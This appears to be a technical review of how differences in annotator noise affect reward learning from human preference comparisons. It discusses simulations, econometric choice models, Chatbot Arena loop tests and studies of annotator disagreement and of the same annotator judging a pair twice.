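An approximate search can be enough, because the same error bound holds for any ranking that agrees with the picks at least as well as the true ranking does. Zhang and Chen replace the all-or-nothing count of agreements with a smooth curve, make the curve steeper in stages, and then improve the resulting ranking by rearranging a few neighboring items at a time.

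They also applied the method to men's professional tennis matches from 2000 to 2018. The Bradley–Terry fit ranks Roger Federer above Rafael Nadal, while maximum-score ranking reverses their order. Nadal won 24 of their 40 career matches. The true order is unknown, so the example shows only that the methods can disagree even about the best players.

In preference data for language models, a typical prompt has two responses and one vote. With two items, maximum-score ranking follows the majority, so if the better response wins 60% of the time, a single vote gives the wrong order 40% of the time. The method therefore needs repeated votes on the same pairs or some way to pool votes across prompts.

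Features provide one way to pool. Zhang and Chen note that their method is closely related to maximum-score regression, which chooses feature weights so that the sign of the predicted gap matches as many picks as possible. In the earlier example, accuracy and technical depth deserved equal weight, but the logistic fit gave depth only 45% of the weight of accuracy. Annotators favored the better answer in every pair, so with enough data maximum-score regression would recover the equal weights. With weighted features, it would even recover the relative sizes of the gaps, because the order of all combinations of accuracy and depth determines how much depth is worth a given amount of accuracy.

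The method fails when something other than merit decides which answer most people pick. If a bias toward the worse answer leaves the better one with only 40% of the picks, as in the earlier example, maximum-score ranking will tend to put the worse answer first, and more votes will make this more certain. Skewed noise, as in the lottery example, can have the same effect.

Some of these biases are avoidable. If annotators tend to choose whichever response they see first, showing each pair in random order is enough to keep the better response's overall share of the picks above one half, because that response gains as much log odds in one position as it loses in the other. But random order doesn't correct a preference for confident prose, since the prose is just as confident in either position.

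## Simulations with known rewards and known noise

In a simulation, researchers choose the true rewards and each judge's β, generate the judges' choices, and compare the fitted rewards with the true ones. They can vary the number of comparisons to measure how much estimating the noise helps at realistic sample sizes.

### Calibrating β on known rewards

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) tests whether measuring a person's β before learning their rewards helps. The simulated person compares routes across a 10-by-10 grid of tiles in four colors. Each color has a reward, and a route is worth the sum of the rewards along it. The learner considers 1,000 candidate reward functions, each a list of four numbers whose squares add up to 1. It updates the probability of each candidate by Bayes' rule after every answer, then plans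 a route using the average.

To calibrate β, the experimenters give the person a known reward function, such as a high value for red tiles and a low one for blue, and ask them to make choices according to it. They ask five questions for each of four such functions and estimate β from the 20 answers by maximum likelihood. The learner then asks five questions about the unknown reward. Ghosal and colleagues compared this method with a default that assumes β = 1 and an oracle that knows the true β.

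When the simulated person was very noisy, the calibrated fit led to much better routes than the default and did about as well as the oracle. When the person was more reliable than the default assumed, all three did about equally well. The default's reward estimates were less accurate in that case, but the errors hardly affected which route came out best.

The average error in the fitted β was 0.06 for comparisons, though the paper does not report which values of β this average covers. The Fisher information for a logistic choice implies that 20 comparisons give a standard error of at least about a third of β, even if the experimenters choose the best possible pairs. An estimate this imprecise is still much better than using a default β that is ten times too high.

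Calibration is harder outside a game because, as Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge, it requires getting someone to adopt a known reward function. One alternative is to use money. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* offers people options with different payments and estimates each person's β from how strongly the known payment differences affect their choices.

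In Ghosal and colleagues' main simulations, β is the same for all of a person's comparisons. The results therefore show the effect of getting a person's overall noise level wrong, not the effect of noise that varies between comparisons.

### Why overestimating β does more harm

A wrong overall β is harmless in an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit because the fitted rewards can scale up or down to compensate. Ghosal and colleagues' candidate rewards cannot be rescaled this way because they all have the same length.

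Suppose the learner considers only two candidate rewards. The first gives 1 for each red tile and nothing for any other tile, and the second does the same for blue tiles. The first is correct, and the person's true β is 1. The person compares four pairs of routes that differ by one red tile and picks the route with the extra red tile in three of them, about as often as β = 1 predicts. If only blue tiles counted, every pair would be a tie, and these four picks would have a probability of 1/16.

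| Assumed β | Probability of the picks if red counts | Probability if blue counts | Ratio, red to blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.081 | 0.063 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 0.105 | 0.063 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 0.041 | 0.063 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.063 | 0.0007 |

If the learner assumes a β of 0.3, it still favors the right candidate, but less confidently. If it assumes a β of 10, a single mistake nearly rules that candidate out. More answers would not help, because even with unlimited data the learner chooses the wrong candidate whenever it assumes a β above about 2.2. A learner that could give red any value would avoid this problem, because it would set β times the value of red to 1.1, which reproduces the 75% majority. If it assumed a β of 10, it would value a red tile at 0.11, which is too low but still positive.

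The asymmetry comes from the logistic curve. When a pick agrees with a candidate reward, assuming too low a β can lower the pick's log likelihood no further than −0.69, the value for a coin flip. When a pick goes to the option that the candidate reward rates lower by Δ, its likelihood is at most e^(−βΔ), which falls toward zero as the assumed β rises. Ghosal and colleagues prove this bound. They also prove that if the person never makes a mistake, the true reward has the highest likelihood, possibly tied, whatever β the learner assumes. They advise assuming a lower β when its value is uncertain.

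This advice has an exception when the learner also chooses what to ask. In one test, the simulated person could give demonstrations (β = 0.1), comparisons (β = 10), or a signal to stop the robot (β = 1). A learner that assumed β = 1 for all three underestimated how informative the comparisons would be. Using the correct β to select questions mattered more than using it to interpret the answers.

A neural reward model with unbounded output behaves like the fit that can give red any value, so a wrong overall β does little damage. Limiting the size of the rewards, for example with a bounded output or a strong penalty on large weights, would make a wrong β harmful again.

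### One noise level for each annotator

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models*, simulated nine judges who share the same rewards but have different β's. The judges compare 20 items, with true rewards spread uniformly between 0 and 1. Three judges have a β of 2.5, 5 or 10, and the other six have a β of 0.25, 1 or 2.5. When the rewards of two items differ by a third, a judge with β = 0.25 chooses the better item 52% of the time, and a judge with β = 10 chooses it 97% of the time.

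The method estimates the items' rewards and the judges' β's together. It starts with every β at 1, adjusts the rewards by a small step that makes the recorded picks more probable, then does the same for the β's, and repeats. The baseline fits all the picks with a single scale. Jin and colleagues measured the results with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of items and −1 when they disagree on every pair. With 20 items there are 190 pairs, so a tau of 0.9 means that about 10 are in the wrong order.

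Each judge could answer up to 380 questions, two for every pair. The table gives averages over 100 runs with logistic noise.

| β of three judges | β of six judges | Share of questions answered | Tau, single-scale fit | Tau, a β for each judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.25 | 40% | 0.671 | 0.769 |
| 2.5 | 0.25 | 80% | 0.767 | 0.850 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 20% | 0.712 | 0.882 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 80% | 0.879 | 0.964 |
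| 10 | 2.5 | 80% | 0.959 | 0.972 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 20% | 0.820 | 0.807 |

These errors come from limited data, unlike the reversals that theory predicts for some kinds of unequal noise. The judges agree on the rewards, and each judge answers a random set of questions, so with enough data the single-scale fit would also find the true order. It needs more data because it gives a near-random pick as much weight as a careful one.

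We can estimate how much more. For a close pair, a pick by a judge with coefficient β carries information about the gap in proportion to β². A fit that ignores who made each pick sees only the average β, so its information per pick is proportional to the square of that average. The share of the available information that it uses is therefore

(average β)² / average of β².

With three judges at β = 2.5 and six at 0.25, the average β is 1 and the average of β² is 2.125, so the single-scale fit uses 47% of the information and needs about 2.1 times as much data. This matches the table, where the single-scale fit does as well with 80% of the questions answered as the other fit does with 40%. When the three better judges have β = 10, the formula predicts a factor of 2.7, but the factor in the table appears to be about four. The formula is less accurate in this case, probably because many of the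 gaps are too large for the approximation.

In the last row of the table, the nine β's are all equal. Estimating each one separately adds parameters, which makes the ranking slightly worse when there are few answers.

Jin and colleagues also simulated adversarial judges by giving a third of each group a negative β, so that they tend to pick the worse item. With β magnitudes of 10 and 0.25 and 80% of the questions answered, the single-scale fit's tau fell from 0.879 to 0.614, while the fit that estimates each judge's β had a tau of 0.966. A fit that estimates a negative β for a judge can reverse that judge's picks and use them as evidence. But reversing every reward and every β leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the method has to assume that most judges are honest, which it does by starting every β at 1. This assumption may not be enough when there are few answers. In one setting with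 20% of the questions answered, tau averaged 0.71 with a standard deviation of 0.38, so some runs probably produced a nearly reversed ranking.

*Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) poses the same estimation problem for crowdworkers and restricts β to between −1 and 1. The negative values allow for adversarial workers.

These judges don't need calibration if only their relative reliability matters, because the choices of people who share the same values reveal the ratios between their β's. *Relatively Rational* (2024) uses this to estimate rewards and relative β's together. In its action-advice task, people advise an agent on what to do, and the agent builds its policy from the learned rewards. These policies performed better than those learned by assuming equal rationality. This result complements Jin and colleagues' rankings, because a policy depends on the sizes of the rewards as well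 as their order.

### Noise that depends on the annotator's background

A large preference dataset may have more than a thousand annotators, each with only a few comparisons, which is too little to estimate every β separately. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, instead calculate β from what is known about the annotator, such as age, education and experience with language models. In their model,

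P(first response preferred) = σ(β(x) θ·z), with β(x) = ψ₀(x) + γ·ψ(x).

Here x describes the annotator, ψ₀ and ψ are features calculated from x, and z is the difference between the two responses' features. The weights θ determine the rewards, and the weights γ determine how β depends on the annotator.

The fit alternates between two steps:

1. Hold γ fixed, so that every annotator has a known β. Multiply each comparison's z by that β. The remaining problem is an ordinary logistic regression for θ, so take one step downhill on its loss.
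2. Hold θ fixed, so that every comparison has a known reward gap. Multiply each annotator's features by that gap. This gives another logistic regression, now for γ, so take one step downhill on that.

Each of these problems is convex, meaning that its loss never rises above the straight line between any two points on its graph, so every local minimum is a global one. The joint problem is not convex, because the prediction depends on the product of β and the reward gap. Suppose annotators choose the better of two responses 73% of the time, so the product should equal 1. A β of 2 with a gap of 0.5 and a β of 0.5 with a gap of 2 both fit perfectly. Halfway between these solutions, β and the gap are both 1.25, and their product of 1.56 gives a prediction of 83%, so the loss is higher there than at either solution.

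Liu and colleagues fix the coefficient of ψ₀ at 1 because β could otherwise be multiplied by a constant and the rewards divided by it without changing the predictions. This rules out the two equivalent solutions in the example but does not make the joint problem convex. They give a case with two comparisons in which the loss has a saddle point at θ = 0. The choice of ψ₀ also determines the signs of the rewards, because it assumes that this feature makes an annotator more reliable. If the feature made annotators worse than chance, the fitted rewards would have reversed signs.

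Their convergence theorem therefore requires a starting point close enough to the true θ and γ. It also requires small steps, features that vary enough to separate the weights, and a weak enough interaction between the two sets of weights. The total squared error after T rounds with n comparisons is then, with high probability, at most

ρ^T b² + c log(1/δ) / ((1 − ρ)n),

where b limits the distance of the starting point from the truth, ρ is between 0 and 1, c is a constant, and δ is the allowed chance of failure (up to an extra 1/n). The first term is the error left over from the starting point, which shrinks by a constant factor in every round. The second is sampling error, which only more comparisons can reduce.

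In the simulation, the prompts and responses are random numbers, the reward has three weights, and β equals x + x²/3 + x³/2, where x is a standard normal variable. Liu and colleagues started the fit at random points, not ones chosen to be near the truth, and the estimation error still fell as the number of rounds and comparisons grew. They then tested the 95% confidence intervals in 2,000 runs:

| Comparisons | Parameter intervals that contain the true value | Average width | Reward intervals that contain the true value | Average width |
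|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 95.8% | 2.55 | 91.7% | 0.77 |
| 400 | 94.8% | 1.64 | 92.2% | 0.51 |
| 600 | 95.2% | 1.26 | 95.3% | 0.42 |

The reward columns are for one prompt and response whose true reward is about 0.18. The intervals are reliable but wide. Even with 600 comparisons and only five parameters, the average parameter interval extends 0.63 on either side of the estimate, while the true parameters lie between 0.25 and 0.5.

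Liu and colleagues did not fit a single-scale model to these data, so the simulation does not show how much estimating β improves the reward estimates. A single-scale model would have been an easy baseline to beat, because this β has the same sign as x, so half of the simulated annotators tend to prefer the worse response. When the gap is 1, the annotators as a group choose the better response only about 52% of the time.

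The theory implies that estimating γ uses up some of the information about θ, so the intervals for the rewards are wider than they would be if every β were known. A single-scale fit leaves out this adjustment, so its intervals are narrower, but they may be centered on the wrong value if β varies.

Liu and colleagues also applied their method to PRISM, a dataset of ratings by 1,500 people from 75 countries. They turned the ratings into 42,306 comparisons and used a small language model to calculate the responses' features. The estimated β was higher for people aged 55 to 64 than for the youngest group. It was also higher for people somewhat familiar with language models, but fluency in English had almost no effect.

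These differences may reflect something other than care or skill. PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, so some groups may have seen responses that were further apart in quality. A group whose tastes are close to the average will also appear more reliable, because the shared reward predicts its choices better.

### Choosing whom to ask

If annotators differ in reliability, a developer can save money by asking only the reliable ones. Suppose three of nine annotators are right 99% of the time and the other six are right 55% of the time. The number of comparisons needed is roughly proportional to 1/m², where m is the amount by which accuracy exceeds one half. For the reliable annotators m is 0.49, and for an annotator chosen at random it averages 0.20, so choosing at random takes about six times as many comparisons.

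Wu, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Sampling for Heterogeneous Rank Aggregation from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, identify the reliable annotators while ranking the items. Their algorithm inserts items into a sorted list one at a time, repeating each comparison until confidence in the answer is high. Once an item is in place, its position shows which annotators' earlier answers about it were probably right. The algorithm then stops querying any annotator who is clearly less accurate than another.

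With nine simulated annotators, three more accurate than the rest, and between 10 and 100 items, the algorithm needed slightly more comparisons than one given the best annotator in advance. A simpler method that first tests all the annotators on one pair and then uses the apparent best was sometimes worse than choosing at random, because the testing used more comparisons than it saved. Wu and colleagues' algorithm has a similar limit. If the number of annotators is not small compared with the square root of the number of items, no annotator answers enough questions early on to be ruled out.

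These simulations give each annotator the same accuracy on every pair, but real annotators have specialties. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) let β depend on the question as well as the labeler. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett and colleagues, 2023) studies how to choose among teachers. Liu and colleagues describe this approach as assuming that each teacher's area of expertise is known. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) also varies β with context, lowering it where cognitive biases are likely to distort the choice.

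If every annotator can have a different β on every question, their choices determine only the product of β and the reward gap, as when each pair has its own noise level. Knowing the annotators' expertise in advance avoids this problem. Without that knowledge, a developer could test the annotators on questions with known answers in each subject, but would then have to assume that their β is the same on the other questions in that subject.

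The most reliable annotator is not always the most informative. When the β's are known and two responses have nearly equal rewards, a pick from an annotator with β = 3 gives about 36 times as much information about the reward gap as a pick from one with β = 0.5. But when the gap is 3, the annotator with β = 0.5 gives about 34 times as much information as the one with β = 3. The annotator with β = 3 almost never makes a mistake on that pair, so their picks show which response is better but not by how much. A pick is most informative about the size of a gap when the annotator has about a 92% chance of choosing the better response. If the developer only needs to know which response is better, the most reliable annotator is always the best choice.

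### Judges who do not follow the model

In most of these simulations, the judges follow the same model that the researchers fit, so the measured improvements are best cases. Jin and colleagues, however, also tested CrowdBT, an older method that assumes each judge has a fixed chance of reporting the opposite of a Bradley–Terry choice. Their simulated judges do not behave this way, yet CrowdBT did almost as well as the correct model. With β's of 10 and 0.25 and 80% of the questions answered, its tau was 0.962, against 0.964 for the correct model and 0.879 for the single-scale fit. A rough estimate of each judge's reliability may therefore provide most of the improvement over a single-scale fit.

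Ghosal and colleagues simulated judges with systematic biases. Some were myopic and gave too little weight to rewards late in a route. Others gave too much weight to the most intense moment, and others were too optimistic about where their moves would lead. For comparisons by myopic judges, calibrating β substantially improved the learned rewards, but only when the bias was mild enough that a learner that knew its exact form could also recover the rewards.

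The clearest results come from demonstrations by judges who were both myopic and drawn to intense moments. On a scale where 0 is ideal behavior and 1 is no better than random movement, the shortfall was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with a calibrated β and 0.05 with a correct model of the biases. A lower β helps because the learner gives misleading choices less weight. It does not correct the bias, and it did not help with demonstrations by overly optimistic judges.

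The benefits of estimating β are less clear with real people. Ghosal and colleagues had seven people give comparisons and demonstrations in the grid game. Calibrating β improved what the learner inferred from demonstrations, which participants gave under time pressure with a slippery control. It made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), because participants answered those almost perfectly.

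Jin and colleagues asked 199 online workers which of two countries has more people. Each worker judged 16 of the 105 possible pairs of 15 countries. With each method at its best setting, the single-scale fit misordered 13 pairs and the fit with a β for each worker misordered 11. Each pair received about 30 answers on average, so chance alone probably does not explain most of the remaining errors. Some may come from near-ties, such as Ethiopia and the Philippines, and others from misconceptions that many workers share. Weighting workers by reliability cannot correct a shared misconception, and may give more weight to the workers who hold it most consistently.

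Differences in taste can make the estimated β's misleading. Suppose all annotators are equally careful, but two thirds judge answers only by accuracy and one third only by brevity. If the two features vary independently and by equal amounts, and all the log odds are small, a single-scale fit gives accuracy twice the weight of brevity.

A fit with one shared reward and a β for each annotator begins with the same weights if every β starts out equal. These weights predict the accuracy group's choices better, so the method then estimates β's twice as high for that group. Giving the group's choices twice the weight raises the ratio of accuracy to brevity from 2 to 4, which raises the ratio of the β's to 4. If each step is solved completely, the ratio doubles in every round. In the end, the reward ignores brevity, and the annotators who value it have an estimated β of zero, as if they had chosen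 at random.

If researchers simulated these annotators and treated accuracy as the true reward, this fit would look perfect and the single-scale fit would look biased. If the target were the average of all the annotators' rewards, the single-scale fit would have the right weights instead.

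## Measurements of how much noise varies in human judgments

Researchers choose each β themselves when they simulate judges, but measuring β in real people is harder because researchers can infer only the product of β and the reward gap from people's choices. The cleanest measurements come from perceptual tasks, where the experimenter knows how far apart the two items are. Nobody knows the gap for consumer goods or chatbot responses, so researchers study many choices by the same person, look for inconsistencies in pooled votes, or ask the same question twice.

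If the comparison schedule is balanced and annotators are assigned at random, differences in noise between annotators leave the items in their true order, but noise that varies with the item or the pair can reverse that order.

### Perceptual judgments with a known gap

Tavares, Perona and Rangel (2017), in *The Attentional Drift Diffusion Model of Simple Perceptual Decision-Making*, studied how visual attention affects simple choices. Xing reanalyzed data from one of their tasks. In 31,854 trials, 25 people compared two rotated bars and picked the one closer in angle to a target. The experimenters set the angles, so the true gap is known for every trial and ranges from −3 to 3 steps.

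Xing fitted a logistic curve to the choices. Its slope is β per step of the gap, which came to 1.14 for the pooled data and ranged from 0.45 to 2.70 across individuals. The fitted curves imply these accuracies:

| | β | Correct at a gap of 1 | Correct at a gap of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisiest person | 0.45 | 61% | 79% |
| Pooled choices | 1.14 | 76% | 97% |
| Most reliable person | 2.70 | 94% | 99.97% |

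This range is too wide to be explained by chance. Each person made about 1,270 choices, so the standard error of an individual slope would be 0.2 or less if all the gaps were about equally common. Differences in taste cannot explain the range either, because the target angle makes the right answer the same for everyone.

The two extremes exaggerate how much people typically differ. If the logarithm of β is roughly normal, a sixfold range among 25 people means that about two thirds of them are within a factor of 1.6 of the median. With random assignment, a single-scale fit to such a group would use about 80% of the information in close comparisons. The same formula gave 47% for one group of Jin and colleagues' simulated judges.

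These data provide little evidence on whether noise depends on the pair being compared, because every comparison involves two bars of the same kind, much like Thurstone's lifted weights. The experiments with rectangles and lotteries provide better evidence.

Xing also measured how much a choice and a response time each reveal about the gap. A single choice provided 0.33 bits about which bar was closer, but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the gap. The second figure is so low because either bar was equally likely to be the closer one, so someone is as likely to pick the left bar when the gap is small as when it is large.

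A response time provided 0.035 bits about the size of the gap, far more than the choice did. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds at the largest gap. Each response time is still a weak signal. Distinguishing four gap sizes can take up to 2 bits, so a researcher might need dozens of response times for each pair.

At a given gap, each extra second spent looking at one bar was also associated with an increase of 0.91 in the log odds of choosing it, almost as much as a full step of the gap. People may look longer at the bar they are about to pick, so this association alone doesn't show that looking affects choosing. But Tavares and colleagues also manipulated attention directly and found that this biased choices as their model predicted, so at least part of the effect is probably causal. The effect is a bias toward the bar people look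 at longer, not a change in β. Results from rotated bars can't show whether a response that takes longer to read gains a similar advantage.

### Consumer choices and the dispute over scale and taste

Economists have long studied β in choice experiments, where respondents choose between hypothetical products described by their attributes. In 1993 Swait and Louviere proposed comparing two groups or datasets by first testing whether one set of attribute weights is a constant multiple of the other. If it is, the two groups may have the same tastes and differ only in how noisily they choose. This test is the constant-ratio test for annotators, applied to whole datasets.

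Fiebig, Keane and colleagues (2007), in *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, extended the idea to differences between individuals. In their scale model, person n chooses product i over product j with probability

P(i over j) = σ(β_n w·(x_i − x_j)),

where x lists a product's attributes and w lists weights that everyone shares. The personal coefficient β_n averages 1, and its logarithm is normal with standard deviation τ. The usual rival, the mixed logit model, gives each person a separate list of weights, typically drawn from a normal distribution. Fiebig and colleagues also built a general model that contains both.

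They fitted all three models to ten datasets on medical tests, mobile phones, pizza delivery, holidays and charge cards. A model with varying scale ranked best in every dataset by BIC and CAIC, which both penalize extra parameters. This was the general model in seven datasets and the scale model in three. By AIC, which has a lighter penalty, the mixed logit ranked slightly better for the two datasets on charge cards.

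In a dataset on whether women would have a cervical smear test, τ was estimated at 0.89, so a woman one standard deviation above the middle had about six times the β of a woman one standard deviation below it. In a dataset on holidays, τ was estimated at 1.0, a ratio of about seven. The ratio for the rotated bars is only about 2.5.

Fiebig and colleagues also found a hint that noise depends on what people are choosing. Letting scale vary accounted for a much larger share of the improvement in fit in the four datasets on medical tests and phones than in the six on pizza, holidays and charge cards. They suggest that scale matters more when the options are complex, but call this preliminary. The datasets also differed in respondents and design, so complexity is only one possible explanation.

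Some respondents nearly always chose the same option whatever its attributes. When Fiebig and colleagues let β_n multiply the fixed appeal of each option as well as its attributes, τ often became implausibly large, because the model fitted these respondents by giving them an enormous β. An annotator who always picks the first response could similarly distort a reward model that has personal β's and a term for position.

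Hess and Rose, in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, argue that this line of work misreads its results, because only the product of β_n and a person's weights can be inferred from that person's choices. Suppose one traveler's log odds rise by 2 for each hour saved and by 1 for extra legroom, while another's rise by 1 for each. The first traveler could have twice the β, the same weight on time and half the weight on legroom. The two could also have the same β and the same weight on legroom, with the first putting twice the weight on time. Both accounts predict the same choices.

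If people differed only in β, their weights would be perfectly correlated, and differences in taste would weaken that correlation. A mixed logit model that lets the weights correlate freely therefore already allows for differences in scale. Hess and Rose attribute the better fit of the scale models to the shape of the distributions. Multiplying a normal variable by a lognormal one gives a distribution with longer tails, which may fit the data better whatever causes them.

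Fiebig and colleagues had partly conceded the point. They wrote that differences in scale are equivalent to proportional differences in weights, and that the two kinds of model are different ways to describe how weights vary. In their simulations, the average estimate of τ was 0.891 when the true value was 0.890. But the simulated respondents followed the general model, so this shows only that the estimate is accurate if the model is right.

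Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and scale in mixed logit models*, made the criticism more precise. They showed that the general model is a restricted form of mixed logit and that, as usually applied, it allows for differences in scale but no other source of correlation between weights. If people who want a cheap holiday also tend to want a short flight, such a model would treat this shared taste as a difference in β and overestimate τ. In five of the seven datasets where the general model performed best, a version without correlated tastes scored better on BIC and CAIC. Fiebig and colleagues' own simulations showed that these criteria tend to select that version even when tastes are correlated.

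Hess and Rose still accept that β probably varies from person to person, and think this may explain why travelers who respond strongly to time often respond strongly to cost as well. They object to estimating the variation from choices alone. They accept methods that tie scale to something measured, such as a property of the respondent or the choice, though they warn that unmodeled differences in taste can still distort the result. Hess and Stathopoulos (2013), in *Linking response quality to survey engagement*, linked scale to separate evidence of how engaged respondents were. For annotators, attention checks might provide such evidence.

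This matters for reward modeling because Liu and colleagues took their model of annotators from Fiebig and colleagues, and cite the choice experiments as empirical support for it. Their β depends on measured traits, so both the exemption and the warning apply to it. The τ values from choice experiments are probably best read as upper estimates of how much people differ in noise, since they may include some differences in taste.

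### Pooled votes on Chatbot Arena

If every vote had the same β, the log odds between language models would sum to zero around every closed loop of comparisons, apart from sampling error. Xing tested this on 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes between 64 models. He dropped the ties (31% of the votes) and kept the pairs with at least 100 decisive votes. This left 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes in one connected graph with 43 independent loops.

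Xing then calculated that the cyclic share, the fraction of the squared log odds that no set of scores can reproduce, was 4.2%. Sampling error alone creates some cyclic share, so he fitted a Bradley–Terry model, used it to simulate new votes for the same pairs 2,000 times, and repeated the calculation on each set. The simulated shares averaged 2.5%, and 95% of them were below 3.5%. A share as high as the real one was rare (p = 0.008), and a likelihood-ratio test gave p = 0.007. The first p-value stayed at 0.008 when he required 200 votes per pair instead of 100, but rose to 0.046 when he required only 50.

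The treatment of ties matters more. When Xing counted each tie as half a win for both models, the p-value for the same pairs rose to 0.06, and the result was no longer significant when sparsely compared pairs were included. Counting ties this way moves every pair's win rates toward 50%. If a model wins 80% of the decisive votes and 31% of all votes are ties, its log odds fall from 1.39 to 0.88. Xing suggests that ties dilute the signal with uninformative votes. That is plausible, but a voter who honestly sees no difference has also provided information, so neither treatment is clearly right.

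Even taken at face value, the departure is small. After a rough correction for sampling error, the best scores lose 0.0013 bits per vote, equivalent to missing the true win rates by about 2 percentage points. In Xing's three-item reversal, the cyclic share is 31%. Distortions of the size seen on Chatbot Arena could swap two models that are nearly tied, but probably not two that are far apart. A low cyclic share does not rule out every reversal, because a graph without loops has no cyclic part.

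The cyclic part could also come from pooling Chatbot Arena's votes across many prompts and people, even if β is 1 everywhere. Suppose half the prompts are about code and half are creative. On code, model A leads both B and C by 3, and B and C are equal. On creative prompts, A and B are equal and both lead C by 3. The pooled log odds are then 0.98 for A over B, 0.98 for B over C and 3 for A over C. The first two add up to about 1 less than the third, so the loop does not sum to zero. Xing acknowledges that aggregation could produce the result, and that the result also depends on which pairs the site chose to show. The test is therefore evidence against a single score for each model, but only weak evidence that noise varies.

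### Disagreement between annotators

Datasets with several annotators per pair seem to provide more direct evidence. *Diverging Preferences* examines two of them. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored both responses in each of about 12,000 pairs, and the difference between an annotator's two scores served as a preference. Annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, leaving out pairs where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. Weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

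The researchers read samples of the disputed pairs and assigned causes, often more than one for each pair:

| Possible cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the responses | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear task | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |

They conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than simple noise. The evidence is suggestive but indirect. The table covers only disputed pairs, and many undisputed pairs probably differ in length and format as well. No one asked the annotators to judge the same pairs again, so it is unclear whether a person who chose the shorter answer would choose it again the next day.

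Disagreement rates alone do not show whether annotators have different preferences or make noisy judgments. If four annotators share the same preferences and each picks the better response 88% of the time, they will not be unanimous on 40% of pairs. Fairly ordinary noise could therefore produce about as much disagreement as MultiPref shows. The best evidence for real differences may be that, in 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other. An annotator who was just unsure would be less likely to express a strong preference.

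Agreement also varies by topic. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports. Kappa was 0.50 for law, 0.48 for science and technology, 0.37 for daily life and 0.35 for the arts. If all the disagreement were noise and every pair had the same reward gap, an expert would pick the better report 85% of the time in law and 79% in the arts, and β would differ by a factor of only 1.3. In the earlier example with hard and easy prompts, β had to differ by more than a factor of 2 to reverse the order. But an average over a whole topic can hide much larger differences between pairs, and the reward gaps may well differ between topics too.

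Whether such disagreement is noise affects how well a model could predict the labels. Two experts agreed 71% of the time, and the paper treats this as the upper limit for any model. But if the experts differ only because of noise, a model that always identified the better report could match a single expert's choice up to 83% of the time, because only the expert would make errors.

### The same annotator asked twice

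Repeating a comparison with the same person separates noise from lasting differences in preference. Suppose annotator a picks the first response in a pair with probability p_a, independently each time. The chance that the annotator gives the same answer twice is p_a² + (1 − p_a)². Averaged over annotators, this chance is 2Var(p_a) higher than the chance that two different annotators agree, where Var is the variance across annotators.

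The gap between how often annotators repeat their own answers and how often they agree with one another is small when they differ only in β and large when they have opposite tastes. If half the annotators have β = 0.5 and half have β = 3, and all prefer the first response by 1, they repeat their own answers 72% of the time and agree with one another 67% of the time. If all have β = 3, but half prefer the first response by 1 and half prefer the second by 1, they repeat their own answers 91% of the time and agree with one another 50% of the time.

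Few preference datasets contain such repeats. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people like chatbot responses that draw on what the chatbot remembers about them, includes some. Participants compared pairs of responses to questions from their own ChatGPT history. Ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier judgments. The last column below shows how often a person would pick the response they usually prefer, if their two judgments of each pair were independent and all pairs were equally noisy.

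| First answer | Same response preferred again | Implied chance of picking the usual favorite |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (59%) | 71% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 (74%) | 85% |
| All | 51 of 75 (68%) | 80% |

These people judged answers to their own questions, so differences between annotators cannot explain the changes. They changed their minds about as often as two experts disagreed about the research reports. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but the similar rates suggest that noise in each person's own judgments is large enough to account for much of the disagreement between people.

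With only 75 repeats, the figures are rough, and the difference between slight and strong preferences could easily be due to chance. Participants could answer "about the same", and the published rates seem to count a switch to that answer as a change. If so, the rates understate how often people stuck with their choice. The researchers nevertheless considered the slight preferences too unreliable and used only the strong ones to test their reward model.

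*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) measures both consistency and agreement, but in ratings of how similar two responses are rather than in preferences. Annotators rated some pairs again after a substantial delay, with the responses in reverse order, and their ratings were highly stable. Agreement between annotators was lower. Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa is 0 at chance and 1 at perfect agreement, was 0.61 for similarity of form and 0.33 for similarity of meaning. Annotators who are each consistent but disagree with one another probably understand "similar in meaning" differently, which a lower β for each of them would not describe well.

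In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), fifty annotators compared pairs of responses and then explained their choices. On a fifth of the trials, the explanation page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They failed to notice 91% of the time, and many defended the response they had rejected. This measures memory for a choice more than noise in making it. The page did not show the two responses side by side, so an annotator with a high β could also miss the switch.

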